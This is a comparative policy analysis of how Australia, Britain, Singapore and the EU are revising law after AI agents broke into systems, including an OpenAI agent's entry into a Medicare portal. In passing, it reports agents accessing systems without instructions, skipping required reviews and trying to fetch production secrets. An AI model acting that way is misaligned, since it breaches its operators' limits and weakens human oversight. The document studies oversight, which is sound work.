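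The e-mail went to an address where the public could send security tips, and staff checked it only once a day, according to The Straits Times's *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia's security team found the e-mail on the afternoon of September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail. The institute should have been among the first to know, because it was supposed to collect reports of gaps in the law.

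Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Checking an inbox once a day is too slow for that. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported that a 2024 audit had already found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

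The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the review to assess whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for purpose when a cyber incident involves AI. The review had to consider what companies and agencies should report, how government bodies should work together, and what AI companies should have to share during an incident. It also had to consider whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. The terms set no due date and did not require PM&C to publish anything.

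Reviewing the law and the government's response together was useful, because a new duty to report incidents would achieve little if nobody monitored the inbox that received the reports. But the participating agencies included Services Australia, whose own response was under review.

The government acted without waiting for the review. At the end of September it ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In October it took down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers overseas had used AI to find flaws in PHP, a popular programming language.

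The review was fast by the standards of lawmaking. But OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face intrusion in July, about two months before the review began, and the government could have asked every question in the terms of reference then. Parliament set up a committee on AI in August, but the government, under its policy of ongoing review, began no similar inquiry until an agent had entered an Australian system and the company had chosen to disclose it.

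### What the review recommended

The recommendations on law deal mainly with reporting and crime. The review asked officials to consider requiring AI companies to report, within a fixed time, cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Companies can currently choose whether to disclose such an intrusion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia has rules on notifying breaches of personal data, but OpenAI's agent apparently took no personal data. A duty that also covered misaligned behaviour would apply even if no data had been lost.

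Computertrends reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, so the industry may not oppose one.

Companies might still hesitate to report something that could lead to a penalty, so the fourth recommendation asks officials to explore "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use what a company tells them against it. These protections could help the government learn of flaws early and repair them, but they could also let a careless company avoid punishment by confessing promptly. A parliamentary committee later suggested that regulators should not be able to base a penalty on the company's own report, but could still investigate independently. Under that proposal, investigators in the Medicare case would have had to find their own evidence of the intrusion,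 which the government had learned about from OpenAI.

The review recommended that officials consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate failure-to-prevent offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the proposal. A company would commit the offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

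This would avoid the problem of intent that weakens the American and Hong Kong hacking laws. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in, or knew that it would. Burke justified it with a comparison to firearms, saying there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI should have had that monitoring in June, and OpenAI might answer that no company had it then. Either argument could succeed unless the law, or a standard made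 under it, described the steps in advance.

The offence might not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because the agent read some files and left a small one behind, which a court might not accept as harm. The proposal also mentions only the company that develops a model, so the offence would not apply to a testing partner like the one in Anthropic's incidents unless it had also developed the model.

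### What is binding and what is only planned

The government announced its regulator on the same day as the recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six duties that frontier AI companies would have under the plan if they want to operate in Australia. They would have to keep security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, rapidly tell the government about incidents, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as technology changes.

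The new regulator would impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke these rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified evaluators would come from and wanted the government to set requirements for their skills. This is a serious question because the institute has less than A$8 million a year.

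News reports made the plans sound more settled than they were. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", but the published recommendation is only that officials consider it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review created no new duty, reporting rule or start date. Albanese may have meant the legislation his government intends to write, which would make reporting compulsory.

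| Subject | What the government accepted on November 10 | What it announced for the new law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by AI companies | Consider a mandatory duty with a time limit | Companies must notify the government rapidly | No general duty to report an agent's intrusion |
| Protection for companies that report | Explore limited-use protections | Not mentioned | No new protection |
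| Criminal law | Consider a failure-to-prevent offence and penalties for the worst breaches of regulation | Update the criminal law | No new offence |
| Independent evaluation | | Companies must allow it | Voluntary |
| Regulator | | A new body with power to impose penalties | Not yet in existence |

Accepting a recommendation to "consider" the failure-to-prevent offence commits the government to very little, because it could consider the offence, reject it, and still have carried out the recommendation. The government has made a firmer promise on the announced duties, saying it will legislate for them.

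The bill's timing is slightly unclear. Albanese said the regulator would be part of AI bills the government was writing (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). cash.ch expected the main bill to reach parliament in early 2027, and on December 1 Information Age also gave 2027. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the national AI standards were due by the end of 2026. These reports could all be correct if the government publishes the standards first and makes them binding later.

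Piper Alderman says the drafters still have to define a frontier AI company, perhaps by a compute threshold, what its models can do, or its revenue. They also have to decide what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, and whether directors could be personally liable.

The government's working description of frontier AI is "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". This description would not go out of date the way a fixed compute threshold might. But a model that meets it in 2026 might not in 2027, when better models exist, even though it could still break into just as many computers. For hacking risks, it would make more sense for the rules to cover a model for as long as its abilities remain dangerous.

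The plan may also miss some companies whose agents could do harm. It applies to companies that want to operate in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere. A foreign developer with no Australian business would lose little if it were barred from the market, and the regulator might find it hard to collect a fine from it.

### A withheld report and a crime that nobody reported

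The government published the review's recommendations but not the full report. Albanese suggested the reason was national security. That is reasonable for any part that describes weaknesses in government systems, particularly when attackers can exploit a flaw within hours. It is much less convincing for the legal analysis. Explaining why an existing offence does or does not cover an AI agent would do little to help a hacker, and lawyers outside government could have checked the reasoning before anyone drafted a bill.

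Secrecy also makes it hard to judge what ministers say about the report. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". He may be right about the specialist agencies, but the public evidence about Services Australia is much less favourable. Nobody outside the government can tell how the review dealt with that evidence.

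In 2022, after hackers stole customer data from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, Albanese ordered a review of the government's cyber functions. The government blocked the release of that review's report too, according to Capital Brief's *Top secret government report on cybersecurity defences blocked from release*.

Most of the public detail about the response came from parliament. On November 23 Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They revealed the nine-day delay in telling the Prime Minister's office and others, and showed that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The rapid review's terms would have allowed the government to withhold all of this.

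No court or police force has examined whether OpenAI broke the law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary committee that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics. The same article states that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, but the police had not reached that conclusion, since they had not investigated. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

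Several Australian AI experts wanted the company prosecuted. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have reported the matter itself, as Hugging Face did. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. A government might also fear that prosecuting the first company to admit an incident would discourage others from doing the same, although ministers do not seem to have given this as their reason.

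Even a failed investigation would still have helped the review by showing which part of the existing offence prosecutors could not prove, and so what a new offence needed to change. Instead, the government has accepted that the criminal law may need reform without publicly establishing that the current law fails.

### Who would keep the new rules up to date

The sixth planned duty requires companies to respond to updated standards, but nothing in the announcement requires the government to update them. Companies could therefore be legally required to follow outdated standards. A review clause in the bill could fix this, and letting the regulator amend the standards directly would be faster.

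In a letter to Albanese on October 12, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which parliament set up in August, recommended an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and carry out rapid reviews of new regulation when required. The committee also wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies, and early access for security agencies to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia.

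Piper Alderman found that each of the six announced duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. Parliament may therefore have influenced the government within a month, but the government may also have influenced the letter. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had marked up a copy before it was sent. The Australian news agency AAP saw the markings, which included suggestions and the word "fine" next to some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock feared that the committee was serving a political purpose. Its two chairs, one from the governing Labor party and one from the opposition Liberals, insisted that it was working independently.

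The chairs have a point, since members from several parties agreed on the letter. But a committee whose job is to hold the government to account should not let the Prime Minister's office comment privately on its draft advice.

In late November the committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations. It called for a standing parliamentary committee on AI, more money for the institute, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' safety institutes. Australia's institute is small, so sharing the work may be the only practical way to evaluate every frontier model.

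A standing committee could keep asking which gaps regulators had reported and what ministers had done about them. Australia's policy of ongoing review has lacked a body outside the government that could do this. The committee could also demand documents, as Payman did, and take evidence from the companies in public, but it could not change the law or force a minister to act. The recommendation is not binding, and parliament would have to agree to set up the committee.

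## The United Kingdom and Singapore: reviews run by ministers without a general AI law

The United Kingdom and Singapore have no general AI law. Ministers choose which laws to review and when, and expert agencies supply much of the evidence. In both countries, new rules on AI hacking would most likely go into a cybersecurity law for essential services, such as power and hospitals. Singapore's law and Britain's rules both date from 2018. In early December 2026, the British government was still trying to get an update through Parliament.

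### From a test result to an open letter

Britain's response began when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, the cabinet minister Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she told them that AISI had found the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had assessed before, and that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

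AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives a slightly longer doubling time, just under five months by February, but adds that the strongest models since then have improved faster. If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and the bill Kendall mentioned in her letter has already been in Parliament for longer than that.

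The letter changed no rules, and companies that ignored it faced no penalty. It urged boards to discuss cyber risks regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance. It also recommended voluntary schemes, including a code of practice on cyber governance and a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The advice was reasonable for ordinary companies, which Kendall expected criminals to target because attackers look for the weakest defences.

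Kendall also promised a National Cyber Action Plan, which she expected soon. Its publication date is now December 9, almost eight months after the letter.

In early August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed the right tool. He did not say how ministers would decide that. ITPro's *Reports* also quotes him as calling Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique". He said that only the US had the same access and that Britain had obtained it through voluntary co-operation.

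### The package of October 12

By October, Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's Medicare breach (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On October 12 he announced a package of measures. Officials would make more use of frontier AI to find flaws in government systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000. The NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

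The work needed no new law, so the government could start immediately. Faster repairs may be the most useful part of the package. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Eight days is still long if attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, as Australia's cybersecurity minister has said.

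The legal part of the package was much smaller. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that almost caused harm. The announcement contained no new legal power, no timetable for legal changes and no duty on AI developers. Narayan asked companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but his request was not legally binding.

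The government replied that these were first steps. It wanted to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Consultation is a fair reason for leaving details open, since a badly defined reporting duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, but it does not explain the lack of a timetable.

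A week later, on October 19, the government proposed amending the bill to help it find out how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. The proposal came 187 days after Kendall's letter. The change would still need delegated legislation, and a consultation with industry would also follow.

The October 12 announcement did not mention the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which contains Britain's main hacking offence. That offence depends on what a person intended and knew, so it has the same weakness as the American and Hong Kong laws when an agent breaks in without instructions.

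### How the bill could cover AI incidents

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. According to Westminster Brief, they cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital services. A minister told Parliament that the regulations had "fallen out of date". Ministers had made them under a power to implement EU law. Britain gave up that power when it left the EU, so a general update needed an act of Parliament.

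The UK's cyber security and resilience bill would cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raise the fines for those that break the rules. Ministers introduced the bill in the House of Commons on November 12, 2025, five months before people outside Anthropic and its partners knew much about Mythos. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons passed the bill on June 16, 2026, and that a Lords committee examined it in early September.

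The department that wrote the bill ceased to exist while the bill was still in progress, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over and proposed 64 amendments. The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, dated December 1, Downing Street was still promising to pass the bill and planned another amendment.

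The bill matters for continuous review because it would let ministers change many of the rules later without another bill. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) describes most of these powers, and a UK government factsheet explains the power over suppliers. The uses in the last column are illustrations, not government plans.

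| Power | Who would hold it | Possible use against AI hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Add sectors to the rules | Secretary of State | Cover food suppliers |
| Make new regulations on the security of regulated services | Secretary of State | Limit what an AI agent can reach inside a hospital's network |
| Issue a code of practice | Secretary of State | Describe how quickly operators should repair known flaws |
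| State strategic priorities | Secretary of State | Put defences against AI attacks at the top of the list |
| Give directions on national security grounds | Secretary of State | Order an operator to disconnect a vulnerable system |
| Designate critical suppliers | Regulators | Place security duties on a company whose software a power station depends on |

The food sector is an example of how the first of these powers could work. MPs asked in June why the bill left the sector out, and Narayan replied by letter in July. In November, several British meat suppliers found their fridges heating up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Once the bill is law, a minister who changed his mind about food could add it by regulation, whereas the 2018 rules would require another bill.

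This flexibility weakens Parliament's control. Clause 37 would give the Secretary of State a Henry VIII power to amend the act by regulation, changing how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny a code of practice needs. The power is unusually awkward because it would let ministers loosen a check on themselves. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing it, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers.

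Other peers wanted to give some of the work to bodies outside a minister's office. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, which has none. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors as new threats emerged, which would have given it a standing reason to look for gaps and report them to ministers. The government rejected a single regulator.

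### The clause on AI agents

Commentators disagree sharply about the clause on AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny.

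Jack Miller argues in *Cyber security* that the clause does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but that many companies never had that oversight. His own company, HelmGuard, found its agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident, and the bill would not require a company to report such a near miss. The example is a good one, although HelmGuard works in AI security and might profit from stricter monitoring rules.

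Smith and Miller could both be right if the clause gives ministers wide powers but only after a narrow kind of incident. Much will depend on the delegated legislation that follows. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, which may mean he has not yet decided what the clause is for.

A power to investigate incidents is also useful only if the government hears about them, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI reported it. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that compulsory reporting would have to be combined with monitoring of agents as they run. She also thought its success would depend on how the law defined "frontier" and "incident", which the Australian drafters have not settled either.

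In May the MP Alex Sobel proposed a more drastic power, which would let the Secretary of State shut down AI systems or whole data centres in an emergency. Operators could challenge the order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Shutting down a British data centre would help if the dangerous system ran there, but it would not stop an agent attacking Britain from a computer in the US.

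### Duties to report and to review

The bill places a modest review duty on the Secretary of State, who must report on the legislation and how it is working, much as ministers must already review many British regulations every five years. A minister could publish a report that identifies a gap and then leave the gap open. The powers to add sectors and make regulations do not depend on the report, so a minister can use them before publishing it.

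The latest proposal would add a second review. In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that payments continued and that there was no evidence of stolen personal data. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the attackers had probably used AI tools and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

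The bill would require a private power company to report such an attack within 24 hours, but it does not yet settle whether its rules should apply to government services like DWP's. The government therefore plans an amendment that would commit it to reviewing the question. This is a weak response to an attack that has already happened. Ministers could instead add government services to the bill now, or at least set a deadline for deciding.

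Burnham also ordered an investigation into the cause of the attack, an expert-led review at DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Like Australia, Britain has ended up relying on short inquiries after an incident. Britain's inquiries mostly cover computers and procedures, whereas Australia's review also had to cover whether the criminal law was adequate. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could take up the legal questions if he wants it to.

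### Singapore's answers of October 6 and 7

Singapore's parliament turned to the subject after news of the Medicare breach. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave written answers on October 6, 2026. Her deputy, Tan Kiat How, took further questions the next day.

Teo said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. This was only partly reassuring, because the Australian government could truthfully have said the same in August, two months after an agent entered its Medicare portal.

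According to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, Tan said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to AI agents. These include risk management processes, incident reporting rules, and principles such as keeping a human accountable. The government was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen" them because agents act more autonomously than earlier systems. He named no statute that might change and gave no date for finishing the review.

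Teo said the safeguards under study would depend on how sensitive the data and systems are, how autonomous the agent is, and how severe and reversible any harm would be. An agent that drafts replies to letters might therefore need little supervision, while one that can change settings at a water plant would need a lot. For riskier uses, Teo said, stronger safeguards could include more rigorous testing, evidence that outsiders can verify, tighter controls on deployment or tighter regulatory oversight. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) describes the stronger safeguards as under study, which does not commit the government to imposing them.

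Most of these safeguards concern the organisations that use agents. Teo also wanted those organisations to limit what an agent can access, monitor what it does and prepare to contain any damage. Tan told frontier-model developers they were welcome to take greater responsibility for the risks, a milder message than Narayan's warning and equally non-binding.

### Codes that change without a new statute

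Singapore has less need than Britain for a new bill because its Cybersecurity Act 2018 already gives the Commissioner of Cybersecurity flexible powers. The commissioner can designate the computer systems behind essential services as critical information infrastructure. The owners of those systems must assess their risks every year, arrange an audit every two years and report certain incidents. The act covers services in fields such as energy, water, banking and health care, as well as government functions, which Britain has just deferred to a review.

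The commissioner sets detailed requirements in codes of practice and can amend them. The codes are not legislation, but the act requires owners to comply with them unless the commissioner grants a waiver. They are therefore much stronger than ordinary soft law, although officials can revise them almost as easily. The commissioner can also give an owner a written direction, and disobeying it without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

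For example, if tests showed that new models could turn a known flaw into a working attack within hours, the commissioner could amend the code to give owners less time to fix such flaws. A bank that missed the new deadline would breach a requirement that parliament had never debated. If one operator's systems were in immediate danger, the commissioner could issue a direction without changing the code for everyone else.

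Reviews run this way can be fast because the expert agency that notices a problem can also change the requirement. But the same agency decides whether there is a problem, and a code that never changes attracts little attention. The Business Times reported no change to the codes in either set of answers, though Tan said regulators were already working with operators on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not".

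The codes also bind only the owners of designated systems, so like Hong Kong's Cap. 653, they place no duties on a developer whose agent escapes from a test. Singapore had to amend the act itself in 2024 to deal with essential services that run on another company's computers. A duty on frontier developers would probably need a statute too.

### The argument for voluntary access to models

Ministers in both countries prefer to ask developers for access to their models rather than require it. Farrell criticised this approach after the Mythos announcement because it left Britain dependent on developers' goodwill. The dispute reopened in early December, when the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that developers must allow independent tests. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal requirement the next day.

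Reynolds argued that frontier models come from the US and, after a delay, from China, so a British law could lead developers to keep their models out of Britain. Britain would then have rules but, in his words, "no one to regulate", and it could not use the models to repair its own software.

Some evidence supports this. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Unlike Britain, the EU has a general AI law, which fits Reynolds's argument. But the gap is only four percentage points, and Britain has had delays without one. Developers in both places still released most of their models on time.

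Teo gave a different argument for Singapore. She said that access to a model does not by itself give a complete picture of the risks, and that a "rigid requirement" might lead companies to share less information. The first point is true, since harm also depends on what an agent is connected to and which safeguards its operator has switched off. But that point is not a reason against requiring access, because a government could require it and still consult other sources.

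Her second point is stronger. A company under a legal duty might hand over only the minimum information, whereas a willing one might send engineers to explain what they are worried about. Singapore is also a small market with little power to insist on more.

Voluntary access can fail for reasons unrelated to the developers. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models. AISI had resumed testing by October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after Britain worked with the developers and the American government. Britain's light approach did not protect its access, though a British statute could not have overruled the US government either. Singapore plans to draw on the findings of other countries' safety institutes, so a similar block would hurt it too.

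The argument for voluntary access is strongest for tests before release and much weaker for incident reports, because a developer does not have to hand over its model to report that its agent entered a stranger's computer. Neither the British nor the Singaporean government has given a good reason for waiting to require such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting duty in Australia, so one in Britain or Singapore would be unlikely to drive them away.

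### What parliamentary questions can enforce

Questions can force ministers to take a position in public. Before October 6 it was unclear whether Singapore had decided against compulsory access to models or had not considered it. Teo's answer settled that and gave reasons that others can dispute. In Britain, Onwurah's question revealed more about the AI clause than the government's announcements had. Burnham read key passages of a private letter from AISI to the Liaison Committee, and the government asked the institute to publish the letter.

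A parliamentary question does not oblige a minister to change a law, finish a review or even answer fully. In the British parliament, a minister who cannot answer can promise to write, and the reply goes into the library of the House concerned instead of the official record of the debate. Narayan explained the omission of food in such a letter several months before the trouble with the fridges, and although the letter was public, the food sector remained outside the rules.

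Parliament has more influence while it is considering a bill, because ministers need its votes. British members could propose a kill switch, powers for AISI or the removal of clause 37, and make the government respond to each proposal. That influence will shrink once the bill becomes law and changes come as regulations, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject. In Singapore, no bill on AI agents was before parliament in October, and the governing party has a large majority in any case. Members there will have to ask again to find out whether the review of the frameworks has produced anything.

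## The European Union: review dates and powers of amendment inside the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets dates for its own revision and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change some of the act's rules without a new law. Other changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet. The act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, almost four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

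### The calendar in Article 112

Article 112 requires the Commission to check two lists every year: the AI practices that the act prohibits, and the uses that it treats as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Wider evaluations begin in 2028, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 112*. One of them concerns the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. These are the main dates:

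| Due | What the Commission must examine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses | First report out on May 20, 2026; no sign of a second |
| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision | Not yet due |
| August 2, 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | Not yet due |
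| August 2, 2029, then every four years | The act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it | Not yet due |
| August 2, 2031 | How enforcement has worked | Not yet due |

The first yearly report came out more than nine months after the act's first anniversary. Article 112 sets no deadline for sending the findings to Parliament and the Council, so the delay was probably lawful, but it meant the evidence was old by publication. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July, and analysed incidents only up to May 31, 2025. The Commission said its next check was due in 2026, so by early December it had less than four weeks left.

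Officials reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that relies mostly on news stories, and examined about 30% of them more closely. They identified one potential gap in the prohibitions, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Most governments that responded wanted no changes yet, because the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025 and nobody could enforce them. The high-risk rules had not started to apply. A review this early could find harmful practices missing from the Act's lists, but it could not establish whether the rules worked.

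One member state suggested prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover this risk and marked the idea for further monitoring. It cited, among others, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. That directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access, so it has the same weakness as the American, Hong Kong and British hacking laws. The suggested ban would not have solved this either, because Mythos is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not build to spread malware.

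The yearly check also leaves out the rules that matter most for frontier models, which are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act sets no date before August 2029 by which the Commission must assess whether that chapter's duties are still adequate, however quickly the models change. The Commission can propose changes earlier if it thinks they are necessary.

Article 112 requires the Commission to carry out reviews. If it failed to do so, Parliament or the Council could formally call on it to act and then take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The court could not tell the Commission what to conclude, and a late or thin report would be much harder to challenge than a missing one. Hong Kong's legislators have no comparable remedy, because no law requires their government's review.

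### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission can amend parts of the act through delegated acts, the EU's main form of delegated legislation. Parliament and the Council chose those parts in advance and kept the most political decisions for themselves.

| What might change | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight existing areas | Commission | Delegated act |
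| The computing threshold for frontier models, and the benchmarks that supplement it | Commission | Delegated act |
| The criteria for designating a frontier model | Commission | Delegated act |
| Whether one particular model counts as a frontier model | Commission | Decision addressed to its developer |
| Recommended ways for developers to comply | AI Office, developers and outside experts | New version of the code of practice |
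| Prohibited practices, new high-risk areas and the duties on frontier developers | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | New legislation |

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the act's term for dangers that could spread across the EU. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

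A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, abilities that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take only about 3.3 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the figure when technical progress makes this necessary, but lowering it would also bring in weaker models that were trained inefficiently. Adding benchmarks, which the same article allows, would address hacking better because a benchmark can measure hacking ability directly.

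To change the threshold, the Commission first drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council must receive the documents at the same time as those experts. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies both institutions, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and it ends early if both say they will not object. Article 97, as restated in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets these periods. An objection from either institution stops the act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, and neither can amend the text.

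The objection period alone can therefore take six months. If the abilities of frontier models double every four months, as Liz Kendall said in April, they would almost triple while Parliament and the Council considered a new threshold. A delegated act is still much faster than the full legislative procedure, and unlike many British regulations under the negative procedure, it cannot take effect before the legislature has had a chance to reject it.

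Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication, or on a later date it specifies, and leaves existing delegated acts in force. The powers initially last five years from August 1, 2024, and the Commission must report on their use about nine months before they expire. They then continue for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, whereas a normal sunset clause ends powers unless they are renewed. The yearly check of the two lists lasts only as long as these powers do, so an objection in 2029 could end the check as well.

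### Designation, alerts and the code of practice

Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold. Parliament and the Council have no period in which to object, because this is a decision about one product. The Commission must apply criteria in an annex to the act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

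Hacking ability is clearly relevant to such a decision. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the act expressly mentions the discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a source of systemic risk. The passage is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the rules but does not itself impose a duty.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission does not have to agree, but the alert allows it to use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

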